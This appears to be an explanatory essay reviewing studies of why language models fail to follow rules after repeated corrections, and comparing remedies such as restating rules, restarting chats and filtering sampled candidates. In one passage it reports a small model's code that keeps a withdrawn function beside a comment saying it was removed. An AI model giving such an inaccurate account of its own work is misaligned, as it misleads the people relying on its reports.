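If conversations stall because each repair breaks another rule, then tasks with a single rule shouldn't stall. The code benchmark MultiCodeIF offers a rough test. In *A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* (2025), two models could repair their code up to four times. After each failure, the model received the task again, along with its previous code and the requirement it had missed. The models' starting scores equal the benchmark's averages for tasks with one rule, so the repair test almost certainly used those tasks.

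| Code that meets its rule | First version | Repair 1 | Repair 2 | Repair 3 | Repair 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63.0% | 71.2% | 76.5% | 82.3% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4o | 62.1% | 70.6% | 74.2% | 77.6% | 78.6% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired between 18 and 25 per cent of its remaining failures in each of the first three rounds, but only 6 per cent in the fourth. GPT-4o's rate fell from 22 per cent in the first round to under 5 per cent in the last. Both models stalled with about a fifth of the tasks still failing. The tasks had no second rule that a repair could break, so regressions can't fully explain the plateau.

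A language model judged compliance with rules that are hard to test, such as a demand for readable code. The checks covered only the stated rule, so a repair that satisfied it but broke the program would have counted as a success. The figures may therefore overstate how well the repairs worked.

### Near-perfect feedback

Perhaps the feedback was not good enough. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested that possibility with mathematics, science and general knowledge questions that have one right answer. A model attempted each question up to ten times. After every wrong answer, a second model, which had the right answer and often a full worked solution, explained the error. A filter removed the final answer from any explanation that contained it.

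Accuracy rose quickly over the first two to four rounds, then much more slowly, and levelled off below the target, which was the score an ideal model would get by making full use of the feedback. Even the best models ended 15 to 25 points short on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, and 3 to 8 points short on GPQA, a set of advanced science questions. All five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, showed the same plateau.

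Better feedback raised the scores. Llama 4 Maverick finished 26.7 points higher on AIME with detailed explanations than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. The researchers used another model, o4-mini, to classify the remaining errors in failed conversations from the two Claude versions on four of the question sets. It attributed between 63 and 100 per cent of these errors to a failure to use clear and accurate feedback, and most of the rest to faulty feedback. Two people who checked a sample agreed with 96 per cent of o4-mini's labels.

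Jiang and colleagues then tested several explanations:

- Overconfidence would mean that models resist correction when they are surest of an answer. The probability a model gave to its first answer did not predict how well it did after feedback.
- Familiarity would mean that models cling to what they know about well-known subjects. Accuracy showed no consistent relation to how often people viewed the relevant Wikipedia pages.
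- Long problems might be harder to repair, but the number of reasoning steps made little difference.
- Some questions might defeat every model. In fact, different models got stuck on different questions.

These results narrow the possible causes but don't establish one, as the researchers acknowledge. The last result is still useful because if one model can correct its answer to a question and another can't, the question isn't impossible, and the second model's failure comes from how it responds to that question.

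Repetition explains some of the plateau. On multiple-choice questions, models often kept returning to one or two options that the feedback had already rejected. With four options, crossing out each rejected one would guarantee a right answer by the fourth attempt. When the researchers sampled 25 answers at a time and threw out any that had already failed, scores improved but still fell short of the target. Making the sampling more random without throwing out repeats helped very little.

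The novelist's task differs in two ways that should help. Many lists would be acceptable, so the model doesn't have to find one hidden answer, and the novelist can state the fault outright. With feedback of that kind, newer models in the *Seq@K* experiments scored near-perfectly on instruction-following tasks. On the harder specialist tasks, detailed feedback still left at least half unsolved. The experiments don't replicate the 2025 study, because the tasks and feedback were different, but they suggest that the plateau has risen on easier tasks and remains on hard ones.

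### Conversations in which the rules change

In all the studies so far, the task stays the same and someone reports each failure. Many real conversations aren't like that. The novelist might settle the names, ask for a scene, add a rule about pronouns and then return to the list. Researchers have studied such conversations separately, and the results look much worse.

An early example, *Multi-IF* (2024), extended the IFEval prompts to three successive requests in several languages. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, models did worse on later requests and in languages that don't use the Latin alphabet. Each request added requirements, so we would expect some decline from the number of rules alone.

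Jia, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *One Battle After Another*, let each conversation run until the model failed three times in a row. An answer counted as a failure if it broke any rule. Their benchmark, EvolIF, simulates a user who moves between topics, returns to old ones, and adds, changes or removes rules.

GPT-5 lasted longest of the ten models, averaging 19.3 answers per conversation, 14.1 of them fully correct. Its longest run of correct answers averaged 8.8. Llama 4 Maverick averaged 8.1 answers, of which 3.9 were correct. Every model's endurance score fell by more than half when patience was set to one point instead of three.

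The researchers also measured recovery, which is how often a correct answer follows a failed one. No model reached 30 per cent. GPT-5 scored 29.1 per cent, although 73 per cent of its answers overall were correct.

The patience rule lowers this score because any conversation it cuts short must end in three failures with no recovery. GPT-5 failed 5.2 times per conversation on average. If three of those failures came at the end, at most 2.2 of the 4.2 failures that had an answer after them can have led to a recovery. Recovery is therefore 53 per cent or less when all the conversations are pooled, which is well above 29 but still well below 73, so failures do come in runs even allowing for the rule.

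The simulated user never corrects the model, so this result doesn't show that models respond badly to correction. The user's messages follow a script of topics and rules and don't mention the failure, even though the broken rule often still applies to the next request. The result gives the novelist a reason to point out a broken rule promptly, because without a correction the model will probably break it again.

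Jia and colleagues noticed that many conversations ended around the fourth or fifth answer and again around the eleventh or twelfth. They take these as points where the accumulated topics and rules become too much for the models. Another, simpler explanation for the early cluster of endings is that no conversation can end before the third answer, and the weakest ones all end soon after it.

### Whether long conversations make models break rules

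*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) studied the separate question of whether a model follows the same rule less well as a conversation goes on. It used 1,400 simulated conversations of 50 requests each. The rules, such as a ban on pronouns or a demand that every reply be snarky, came from real chats and stayed in force while simulated people asked a series of everyday questions. Another language model judged every reply.

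| How the rules were given | Average fall, first to last reply | Fall for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One rule at the start | 26 points | up to 12 points |
| Three rules at the start | 38 points | 25 points |
| One rule at the start, two added later | 63 points | 40 points |
| Rules added or replaced at random | 27 points | up to 12 points |

Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was the best of the 11 models. The third row partly reflects the number of rules, since a reply needs to meet only one at the start and three at the end. But once all three applied, models did worse than when they had received all three at the beginning, so adding rules one at a time seems to reduce performance in itself.

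The judge was somewhat strict. In a test on answers already known to follow or break the rule, it wrongly failed 11.5 per cent of those that followed it and wrongly passed fewer than 1 per cent of those that broke it. This strictness lowers all the scores, but it can't easily explain the decline, because the same judge assessed the first reply and the fiftieth. Some of the decline could have occurred because the software dropped old messages whenever a conversation outgrew a model's context.

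This appears to contradict the COMPLEXIF benchmark, in which Xu and colleagues found that models kept rules about as well in conversations of ten user messages as in conversations of four. The simplest explanation is the difference in conversation length. A fall of 26 points spread evenly over 50 replies would be about 3 points between the fourth reply and the tenth, and the best model's smaller fall would be 1 or 2. A difference that small is easy to miss when the shorter and longer conversations also contain different tasks. The real decline may not be even, but the two results are compatible.

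COMPLEXIF supplied fixed earlier replies, whereas in the 50-request conversations each model had to continue from its own, including any that had broken the rule. Later replies could then copy a single lapse. Canaverde and colleagues tested mostly open-weight models, some of them very small, while the COMPLEXIF tests included several of the strongest models of early 2026.

In another set of conversations, a new rule replaced the old one every five or ten requests. Each time, accuracy returned to about the level of the first reply, even after 40 requests, so conversation length alone doesn't seem to cause the decline. But accuracy then often fell faster than it had after the first rule, so something in the earlier conversation was making the new rule harder to keep following.

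Researchers could measure how much the model's own lapses contribute to the decline by running the same 50 requests twice, once with the model's actual replies in the context and once with replies that all follow the rule. If the decline disappeared in the second run, the lapses would be the cause. If it remained, the distance from the rule would be the more likely cause.

A decline of this size matters most to a novelist who settles the names, then drafts 50 scenes in the same chat and expects the model to keep obeying the ban on the name Riley for every new minor character.

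## How rejected answers and withdrawn rules affect the next answer

The first seven names in the novelist's third revision, starting with Riley, are the first seven names of the original list, in the same order. The exchange is invented, so it isn't evidence about real models, but it shows how a rejected answer could do harm by staying in the context, where the model can copy from it.

Other old text can work against a correction. After the novelist withdraws a rule, the message that imposed it stays in the context, and an instruction not to use the name Riley still contains the name. These effects look alike in a chat because each one brings back something the user no longer wants. Experiments can separate them by changing one piece of the context and keeping the rest the same.

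### Requests spread over several messages

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took 600 complete requests and split each into pieces. One maths problem is to work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the rate, the target and the melting in later messages, at most one per message. Another model played the user and chose which piece to reveal next.

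The 15 models scored 39 per cent lower on average when the request came in pieces. They mainly became less consistent. Their best runs were only 16 per cent worse than with full requests, but the gap between good and bad runs of the same request more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100.

Many failures seem to start when a model answers before it has the facts. In the code and maths tasks, conversations in which the first full answer came in the first fifth of the exchange averaged 30.9 points, compared with 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. Laban and Hayashi suggest that early answers contain guesses that the model later fails to drop. Consistent with this, even correct programs were 27 per cent longer when the request was split across a conversation than when it was given all at once. However, the timing of the first answer was not controlled, and the problems that models answered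 early may also have been harder.

A test in which the user repeated the requirements gives better evidence that the earlier conversation makes later answers worse. The test covered code, maths, database queries and commands for software tools.

| How the model received the requirements | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original request in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces as a bullet list in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
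| One piece at a time | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One at a time, each message repeating the earlier pieces | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One at a time, then a last message restating them all | 66.5 | 76.6 |

The bullet list and the final restatement contain the same requirements, but GPT-4o scored 90.9 when the requirements came at the start of the conversation and 76.6 when they were restated at the end. The earlier messages therefore account for the loss of about 14 points. They include both the user's scattered messages and the model's own attempts, and this test can't separate the effects of the two.

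The novelist gives all four rules in the first message, so the first list isn't premature in this sense. The later objection to place names is closer to a split request, because the model wrote its earlier lists without knowing about it. The novelist also says every time that the answer is wrong, whereas Laban and Hayashi's simulated user never does. Splitting a task doesn't always make the results worse. When the user supplied a document two sentences at a time for translation, the two models tested did about as well as with the whole document, presumably because each part can be translated on its own. Eight names are harder to treat separately because they need different initials.

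### Removing the old answers

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) states the suspicion about old answers as an inequality. If *U* is everything the user has written so far and *A* is the model's earlier answers, then on average

P(correct | *U*, *A*) < P(correct | *U*).

The model would do better without its earlier answers in the context. Researchers can test this by blanking out those answers and running the last step again.

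*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) did so with split maths problems and recovered part of the lost accuracy. In some of the recovered cases, a detail the model had invented early on had carried through to the final answer. In another, faulty reasoning repeated over several rounds had led the model to conclude that the problem was impossible.

They also examined real chats. GPT-5.2 wrote 729 replies within logged conversations, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged that 104 of them (14.3 per cent) wrongly carried something over from an earlier answer. The most common error was keeping the content or style of an earlier answer despite a new instruction. In one of the paper's examples, a user who had received code for UMAP, a method of plotting complex data, asked for a different method, t-SNE. The model's new code kept a setting from the old code, which introduced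 a bug.

When Huang and colleagues replaced the old answers with unrelated text of the same length, the fault disappeared from all 96 replies they retested. They conclude that the content of the old answers causes the problem, not the length of the context. But a perfect result was almost guaranteed, because removing the old answers left nothing to carry over.

The old answers in these logs came from the original conversations, so GPT-5.2 was mostly copying text it hadn't written. It seems to treat any text in the assistant's turns as its own. After one of the replacements, it apologised, saying "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies".

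Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test of the inequality in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, using Laban and Hayashi's split requests and newer models. All five models still scored lower on split requests than on full ones. GPT-5.6 Luna lost the least, at 13.7 points, followed by Grok 4.5 at 16.4, while the small Qwen3-14B lost 22.4. The researchers then replayed 2,973 finished conversations, keeping the user messages but replacing every earlier answer with the word "Acknowledged".

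Replacing the models' old answers raised the average score by only 2.7 points, because large gains and losses nearly cancelled out. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, it turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures, which raised the success rate from 69 to 75 per cent. Scores rose by 22 points for tool commands but fell by 13 for code, where an earlier draft is presumably worth building on. Four of the models scored higher without their old answers, but DeepSeek V3.2 scored 15 points lower.

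This study also controls better for length. In a subset of 264 conversations, replacing the old answers with one word raised the score by 6.9 points, and replacing them with filler of the original length raised it by 6.8. The gain therefore doesn't come from making the conversation shorter.

The novelist already knows that the conversation has failed, so the rescue rate of 51 per cent looks more relevant than the small average gain. That rate is best read as an upper limit on what removing old answers achieves, because a plain second try would also have rescued some of those failures. When Li and colleagues repeated 60 of their most effective replacements of a single answer, only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs, even though the settings kept randomness to a minimum.

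Removing the old list also removes its seven good names, and the complaint that Hazel is a girl's name is hard to interpret without the list it refers to. Huang and colleagues found the same problem in a chat about citations, where the user wrote only "The second one is not working." In their data, keeping the user's messages but dropping all the answers lowered quality somewhat, while replacing each answer with a one-sentence summary often worked better than keeping the full text.

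Harmful answers are difficult to pick out. Li and colleagues took 237 conversations in which splitting the request had lowered the score, and replaced one old answer at a time. On average, 58 per cent of the replacements changed nothing, 32 per cent helped and 11 per cent hurt. The age of the replaced answer made almost no difference, so software that drops the oldest answers would often drop the wrong ones. In the naming exchange, the first list could do as much harm as the latest.

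### Evidence from inside a model

In a language model, *attention* is the calculation that determines how much each earlier token contributes to the processing of the current one. Li and colleagues measured it in Qwen3-14B, whose weights are public, and found that the amount of attention an old answer received did not distinguish the answers whose removal helped from those whose removal made no difference. This result does not support the common explanation that the model copies its old answers because it gives them too much attention.

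They then blocked attention to a chosen answer. In the main tests, this had a clear effect only for tool commands, and only when they blocked both the final reply and all the context after the answer from attending to it. An old answer may therefore act indirectly, by changing how the model processes the user's later messages. In separate tasks that asked for a description of a table, blocking only the final reply from attending to the answer also had an effect. Code showed neither pattern clearly. Too much attention to old answers is therefore a partial explanation at best, and the evidence comes from one small model.

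### Errors that lead to more errors

If models copy from their old answers, they may also copy their mistakes, which is one possible reason for the decline in Canaverde and colleagues' 50-request conversations. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on simple addition. The model received a dictionary that gave each word a number. Each message named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total.

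If a model got each addition right 99 per cent of the time, regardless of earlier results, its chance of having made no errors would fall to half after about 69 additions (ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.99). Qwen3-32B got the first addition right nearly every time, but its chance of having made no errors fell below half within 15 additions, so its accuracy at each step must have dropped as the conversation went on.

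To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's past answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured accuracy at the 100th message. They scored only the latest addition, so starting from a wrong total did not lower a model's score. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect when every past answer was right, so length alone was not their problem, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy. The researchers' explanation is that training teaches a model to write the most likely continuation, which is another mistake when the history is full of them.

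Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were an exception. Their accuracy held steady even when every past answer was wrong, and their written reasoning did not mention those answers. For models without reasoning, removing the history helped, but telling them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

Reasoning gave no such protection in Laban and Hayashi's experiment, where o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost about as much performance as the other models. The difference may arise because the addition task supplies everything the model needs, while a split request leaves gaps that the model fills with guesses. The two reasoning models also wrote replies that were a third longer on average, which left more room for guesses.

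Xu and colleagues found no effect of conversation length, perhaps partly because the earlier replies lacked errors for the models to copy. GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 had written those replies, so the weaker models were continuing from better text than their own.

The main limit of this evidence for the novelist's case is that nobody in the addition task tells the model its past answers were wrong, while a complaint directly follows each of the novelist's rejected lists. These complaints could weaken the influence of the earlier lists on the next answer, but the experiment doesn't show whether they do.

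### Rules that the user has withdrawn

Rejected answers are the model's text and withdrawn rules are the user's, so Zhu (2026), in *Dead text or binding clause?*, isolated the effect of the rule by leaving the model's earlier answers out of the context. The paper's system, ReBIND, records which rules are in force and checks each one with a program.

Each test starts with one of 67 small programming tasks. Further messages ask the model to define extra functions that do nothing, with names such as audit_log and sanitize_args. A later message withdraws the second of these requests and tells the model to stop defining that function. The model then writes its program in one attempt. Including the withdrawn function counts as a relapse. Few programmers would write an empty function called sanitize_args by chance, so false positives are unlikely.

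| Extra functions requested | Relapse when the withdrawal followed at once | Relapse when unrelated requests came in between |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 10.5% | 23.8% |
| 8 | 30.4% | 40.3% |

These figures are for Qwen3-8B, a small model. Two stronger models, Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2.7 Code, never relapsed in about 600 programs each, which puts their true relapse rates below roughly half a per cent. The rise from 1 to 40 per cent shows that relapses can become more common as rules accumulate, but it doesn't indicate how often a leading assistant would relapse.

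It is also unclear whether the result depends on the number of rules or on their similarity. The model had to distinguish the withdrawn request from seven nearly identical ones that still applied. That distinction is easier when a user withdraws a syllable limit but keeps a ban and a rule about initials. Repeating the test with eight rules of different kinds would show how much the similarity contributed.

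Forgetting doesn't seem to be the cause, because Qwen3-8B relapsed in 23 per cent of cases immediately after the withdrawal, and further unrelated messages did not raise the rate. Some of its programs mention the withdrawal but don't comply with it. One contains an unwanted function beside the comment "This was removed as per the latest instruction".

Zhu then changed the text to see what would reduce relapse. In one test, adding a one-sentence note about the withdrawal lowered the relapse rate from 13.5 per cent to 8.7; with an irrelevant note of similar length, the rate was 14.0. That difference is only borderline by the strictest of Zhu's statistical tests. When Zhu replaced the whole conversation with a single list of the rules still in force, the model relapsed in none of 2,968 usable programs, though between 7 and 11 per cent of its outputs were too badly formatted for the checker to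 read. The absence of relapses without the old text is good evidence that the old text caused them.

The model wrote only one program per test, so Zhu's figures don't cover the common case in which a model has already obeyed a rule in several answers. Its context then contains both the rule and those answers, and it could copy from either. This might make relapse more frequent, even in stronger models. The scripts were also in Chinese and covered only Python code.

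For the novelist, whose eight short names might be a coincidence, the right comparison is with lists from chats that never mentioned a syllable limit:

excess relapse = P(all short | limit withdrawn) − P(all short | limit never stated).

Of the 20 neutral names on the blog nancy.cc's list for 2022, 14 have at most two syllables. Eight names picked at random from the 20 would all be that short about 2.4 per cent of the time. A model may produce short names more often than random picks from this list would, so the novelist would need to measure the second term with the same model before attributing the short names to the old rule.

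### Naming the forbidden name

Some users suspect that telling a model "do not use Riley" makes it more likely to use Riley. This is plausible because the instruction puts the name into the context, and the words "do not" have to outweigh the model's tendency to copy from there.

Let *p* be the chance that a list contains Riley when nobody has mentioned the name, and *r* the chance when the user has banned it. The ban helps if *r* is below *p* and backfires if *r* is above it. Suppose that *p* is 40 per cent for a favourite name and that a ban cuts it to 5. The user is much better off, even though the ban sometimes fails. But if the model would have used some other name in only one list in a thousand, and banning it raises that to one in a hundred, the user would have done better to say nothing. (These numbers are invented.)

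Bans do seem to help with favourite names. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues banned a model's 20 most common names, the top name's share fell by more than half, so the banned favourite must have become much rarer. Riley counts as a favourite too, since the novelist banned it because it kept turning up.

The clearest sign that telling a model what not to do can backfire comes from withdrawn rules. In *StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B obeyed 38 per cent of withdrawn rules when a summary listed them under "do not follow", compared with 15 per cent when the summary left them out. But those rules had once been in force and concerned things like format and length, so the result might not apply to a name that the user never allowed.

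In Zhu's experiment, the effect did not appear in the two stronger models. The withdrawal message named the unwanted function and told the models not to define it, and these two never did. *p* was practically zero for such a function, so even a small increase would have been visible in the roughly 1,200 programs. Qwen3-8B relapsed 4.7 per cent of the time when the note replaced the withdrawn instruction with a positive one, compared with 8.7 per cent for the neutral note. This fits the idea that naming what is wanted works better than naming what isn't, but Zhu treats the comparison as exploratory.

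None of these experiments tests a correction like the novelist's, where the rejected list also contains the name. To test this directly, researchers could reply to the same faulty list with "Riley is banned" in half the trials and "replace the first name" in the other half. The second reply identifies the fault without repeating the name. If Riley came back more often after the first reply, repeating the name in the correction would be the cause. If it came back equally often after both, the more likely source would be the copy in the rejected list, which rewording the correction would not remove.

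## What to do instead of sending another correction

After three corrections, the novelist has four lists and can't use any of them. The alternatives to a fourth correction range from a slightly longer message to software that controls what the model can write. They are listed here roughly from least to most effort.

### Restating every rule

The smallest change is to repeat all the rules in the correction: "Riley is banned. The list still needs eight gender-neutral names of at most two syllables, with eight different first letters." In Laban and Hayashi's split conversations, restating the requirements in the last message recovered part of the lost accuracy.

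A general reminder does much less. In *LLM Self-Correction with DECRIM*, Ferraz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) collected 302 requests that real users had sent to AI assistants. One user asked for shorter, more interesting job titles for a customer support specialist, but not "support ninja". Mistral 7B, a small model, met every rule in 75.2 per cent of these requests. Adding the sentence "Make sure to follow all the provided constraints" raised this to 76.8 per cent but made no difference on the IFEval prompts.

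Spelling out the relevant rules works better, at least for small models in long conversations. *GraphIF* (Li, Lin and colleagues, AAAI 2026) tested this on conversations of more than 20 turns. In one example, the user's first message requires every reply to end with a certain sentence, and a much later message asks for a shorter version of the tenth reply. The system searches the conversation for earlier messages that affect the current request and writes out what each one requires. The model then uses these notes to rewrite its first draft.

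| Qwen2.5-7B: replies that meet every rule | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, no rewrite | 51.3% | 23.0% |
| Rewrite with the relevant messages repeated | 63.5% | 31.0% |
| Rewrite with the relevant messages and their rules spelled out | 77.0% | 69.3% |
| The same, but with the messages found in a single pass | 21.7% | 27.7% |

The last row shows that, on the first dataset, a hasty search for the relevant messages produced worse results than the model's unrevised draft, presumably because the note contained the wrong rules. A novelist who has dropped the syllable limit should therefore leave it out of the restatement. The benefit was also smaller for larger models, falling from 37 percentage points for a 3-billion-parameter model to 7 points for a 14-billion one, so a leading model may gain little.

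A full list of rules doesn't always help either. In *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning*, Kawada (2026) gave four open-weight models a running list of the rules so far in puzzles that added new rules at every turn. Accuracy rose by 2 to 3 points for two models and fell by 2 to 3 points for the other two. Kawada suggests that the list took up room the models needed for reasoning. Those lists reached 11 to 13 rules on average, whereas the novelist has four, so restating them is worth a try. But restating the rules leaves the rejected lists in the context, where the model can still copy from them.

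### Asking for one replacement

A correction can also specify what to keep, as in "Replace Riley and keep the other seven names exactly as they are." This is meant to prevent the unnecessary rewriting that lost the novelist Hayden. The user has to find the faulty item first, which is quick in a list of eight names but slow in a long program.

The request can still fail when fixing one rule can break another. The model introduced Hazel in a revision that changed only one name. To prevent this, the novelist has to state every rule the new name must meet: "Replace Skyler with a gender-neutral name of one or two syllables that starts with A, B, D or T."

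Eshghie (2025), in *Repairing Language Model Pipelines by Meta Self-Refining Competing Constraints at Runtime*, automates this kind of combined instruction. In the paper's example, GPT-4.1-nano has to summarise a technical paragraph in under 100 characters and include the words "GAN", "generator" and "discriminator". The first attempt is too long, the second is missing a keyword, and the third is too long again. The software detects this alternation and sends the failed attempts and all the rules to a second call of the same model, which writes one new instruction covering both rules. The next attempt has all three keywords in 86 characters.

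This is a single worked example, and Eshghie did not continue the ordinary retries to see whether they would also have succeeded. The new instruction mostly states the two rules together, which a user could do without any software. The loop detector may be more useful, because it gives a definite point at which to stop sending corrections about one rule at a time.

### Starting again with one complete request

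A new chat removes the rejected lists, the complaints and any withdrawn rules from the context. The novelist has to write one request containing everything learned so far, including later rules such as the objection to place names.

Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, tested restarts on code. They first measured how quickly repair stops working, by fitting the effect of each repair attempt *t* to an exponential curve:

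*E*(*t*) = *E*₀e^(−λ*t*).

A larger λ means a faster decline. The effect falls by θ per cent after ln(100/(100 − θ))/λ attempts. For Llama 3.1 8B, λ was 1.11, so repair lost half its effect after 0.6 attempts and 80 per cent after 1.4. The researchers rounded these up to one and two attempts.

The restart test is better evidence that the conversation is doing harm than the decline alone, which could occur because the easy problems are solved first. Nine models had six attempts at each problem, either all in one conversation or with a restart partway through from only the original task. When the restart came after an estimated 80 per cent loss of effectiveness, all nine solved more problems, by 3.5 percentage points on average. When it came after a 50 per cent loss, the average gain was 4.0 points, but two models solved one problem fewer. Llama 3.1 8B gained most, solving 82.3 per cent of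 problems with the earlier restart, up from 72.6 per cent without one. Most of these models are small and all are old. The strongest of the nine gained least, partly because they had few problems left to solve.

Anthropic similarly advises users of Claude Code, a programming assistant, to clear the conversation after two failed corrections on the same issue and write a better first request. Its guide claims that this "almost always outperforms" a long session of corrections but gives no figures. Anthropic's *Using Claude Code* recommends the less drastic step of going back to the message before the failed attempt and rewriting it. This drops everything after that point and keeps what came before. Some chat applications let users do the same by editing an earlier message.

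A fresh start can go wrong because the model writes a new first draft, which may break any of the rules. It also throws away seven good names unless the novelist pastes them into the new request. For long texts and code, that loss can outweigh the benefit.

### Drawing many candidates and filtering them

The novelist can use a list that contains errors, as long as the model produces enough good names for a program or a spreadsheet to pick from.

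Suppose the novelist opens a new chat and asks for 60 gender-neutral names for American children born in the 2020s, without mentioning the other rules. The model's reply is again invented, but the checks on it are real. A name passes as neutral if it is on the list of 20 common neutral names from the blog nancy.cc.

| Step | Names left | Names removed |
|---|---|---|
| Draw candidates | 60 | |
| Remove repeats | 54 | six repeats |
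| Remove banned names | 50 | Alex, Jordan, Riley, Taylor |
| Keep names that pass as neutral | 14 | 36 names, including Casey, Hayden, Quinn, Rowan and Sage |
| Remove names of three or more syllables | 12 | Dakota, Emerson |
| Choose eight with different initials | 8 | Denver, Phoenix, Remy, Rory |

The 12 names that pass the single-name checks are Ari, Blake, Charlie, Denver, Finley, Parker, Phoenix, Remy, River, Rory, Skyler and Tatum. They have nine initials between them, and choosing eight names with different initials gives 47 possible lists. One of these lists, which meets all four rules, is Ari, Blake, Charlie, Finley, Parker, River, Skyler and Tatum.

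This process can't cause regressions because the model never rewrites an accepted name. Finley needs checking only once, since whether it is neutral, short and permitted doesn't depend on the rest of the list. The program then handles the one rule that concerns the whole list. In the mend-and-break model, *b*, the chance of breaking a rule that was already met, is zero.

The program can also handle later objections without breaking a rule. If the novelist rejects Blake, the program replaces it with Denver, an unused name with an unused initial, and leaves the other seven names as they are.

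Filtering single names is also far more efficient than filtering whole lists. Twelve of the 60 draws, or one in five, were usable. If a model filled eight places with independent draws at that rate, all eight would be usable fewer than three times in a million (0.2⁸), even before checking the initials. A model given the rules would do much better, but it would still have to satisfy all of them in a single list.

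Building the checks may take longer than sending a few corrections. The method fails if too few names pass the checks, and asking the model for more may not help much, because models tend to repeat the same names. The neutrality check also wrongly rejects some rarer names. The novelist could ask for names beginning with a missing letter, use the full birth records, or take names directly from the records instead of using the model.

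A story or an email doesn't divide into parts that a program can check separately, so the user has to generate several whole drafts and keep one that meets every rule. If each draft meets every rule with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* independent drafts does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. For eight drafts with *p* = 0.25, the chance is about 90 per cent. If 25 per cent is only the average across many tasks, eight drafts per task will succeed less than 90 per cent of the time on average, because some tasks are nearly hopeless and others are easy.

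### New drafts or self-revision

Someone with a fixed token limit might instead have the model criticise and rewrite one draft several times. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) tested seven methods on mathematics questions against a baseline that asked the model the same question repeatedly and took its most common answer, using the same number of generated tokens. No method was reliably better than the baseline in any of the 36 comparisons. Ten comparisons were reliably worse, and in all ten the model was inspecting its own output. At 7 billion parameters, the largest size tested, the two methods that always rewrote their answers scored 3.6 to 10.1 points lower than the baseline.

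One method let the model decide whether to try again. The smallest model judged its first answer correct on every question, so it never tried again.

*Adaptive Replay Refinement* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. A model revises a solution under fixed instructions and with no randomness. If the revision is identical to its input, further revisions must be identical too, so the software stops and draws a new solution. In tests, 49 per cent of first revisions changed nothing. On one set of problems, replacing the finished solutions with new ones raised accuracy from 81.5 to 84.6 per cent. With the same amount of computation, the method matched plain repeated sampling on three of five mathematics benchmarks and did worse on the other two.

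*Refining Over Resampling* (2026) favours refinement and uses a method in which the model criticises and corrects each of several drafts. This takes more computation than generating the same number of drafts without correcting them, so a fair comparison has to account for the difference.

These experiments tested revision without outside feedback, whereas the novelist is giving the model feedback. They also rely on mathematics questions having one right answer. Many different lists of names are acceptable, so a vote among them would mean little. Still, the experiments show that asking the model to "check your list again" can be a worse use of effort than asking for another list.

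### Letting a program check every draft

If a program can check whether a draft follows the rules, it can also manage the correction process. It checks each draft, reports the failures to the model and keeps the best version so far. A bad revision then wastes a round but can't replace a better draft.

The quality of the check matters most. Ferraz and colleagues' method, DeCRIM, breaks a request into separate rules. A critic tests the draft against each rule, and the model revises the draft to fix any failures, for up to ten rounds. Ferraz and colleagues tried several critics, with Mistral 7B as the model that wrote the drafts each time.

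| Critic | Real requests: all rules met | IFEval: all rules met |
|---|---|---|
| None, only the general reminder | 76.8% | 60.1% |
| Mistral itself | 75.2% | 60.1% |
| Mistral after training as a critic | 80.5% | 60.8% |
| The benchmark's own checker, with a verified list of rules | 93.7% | 80.4% |

When Mistral critiqued its own output on the real requests, the process took more than four times as long and brought no improvement. When the benchmark's checker provided the critique, the same small model beat GPT-4's scores of 78.8 and 79.3 per cent. The researchers treat that result as an upper limit because the same test was used for both feedback and scoring. But a novelist with exact rules is in the same position, because the goal is to pass the check.

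A text can pass every check without being good. On IFEval, a separate judge preferred the original answer in 30.6 per cent of cases and the final revision in 20.4 per cent.

A lenient checker also undermines filtering. Suppose a quarter of drafts are good, the checker passes all of those, and it wrongly passes a share *e* of the bad ones. The share of accepted drafts that are good is then

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75*e*).

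In Su and colleagues' test, GPT-4.1 as a simple judge wrongly passed 347 of 429 bad texts. At that rate, only 29 per cent of accepted drafts would be good. Their best checker wrongly passed 23, and at that rate 86 per cent would be good. Generating more drafts doesn't improve either percentage.

### Reporting which rules conflict

Kawada's study, from an ICLR 2026 workshop, tested a more elaborate form of feedback on 816 puzzles about seating, scheduling and logic. Its benchmark, DRIFT-BENCH, is separate from DriftBench. As each puzzle unfolds, software extracts the rules into a list, and a solver checks whether they can all be true together. If they can't, the solver finds a *minimal unsatisfiable subset*, a set of conflicting statements that becomes consistent if any one is removed. The model receives that set and tries again, up to twice. If the rules are consistent but the answer breaks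 one, the model gets a general notice of the problem and also retries.

This method scored highest for all four models, beating the best alternative by 1.8 to 15.0 percentage points. In 98 to 100 per cent of the remaining errors, the listed rules did not contradict each other, but the answer broke at least one of them. For example, a scheduling assistant might accept that Bob is not free on Tuesday and then book him for Tuesday.

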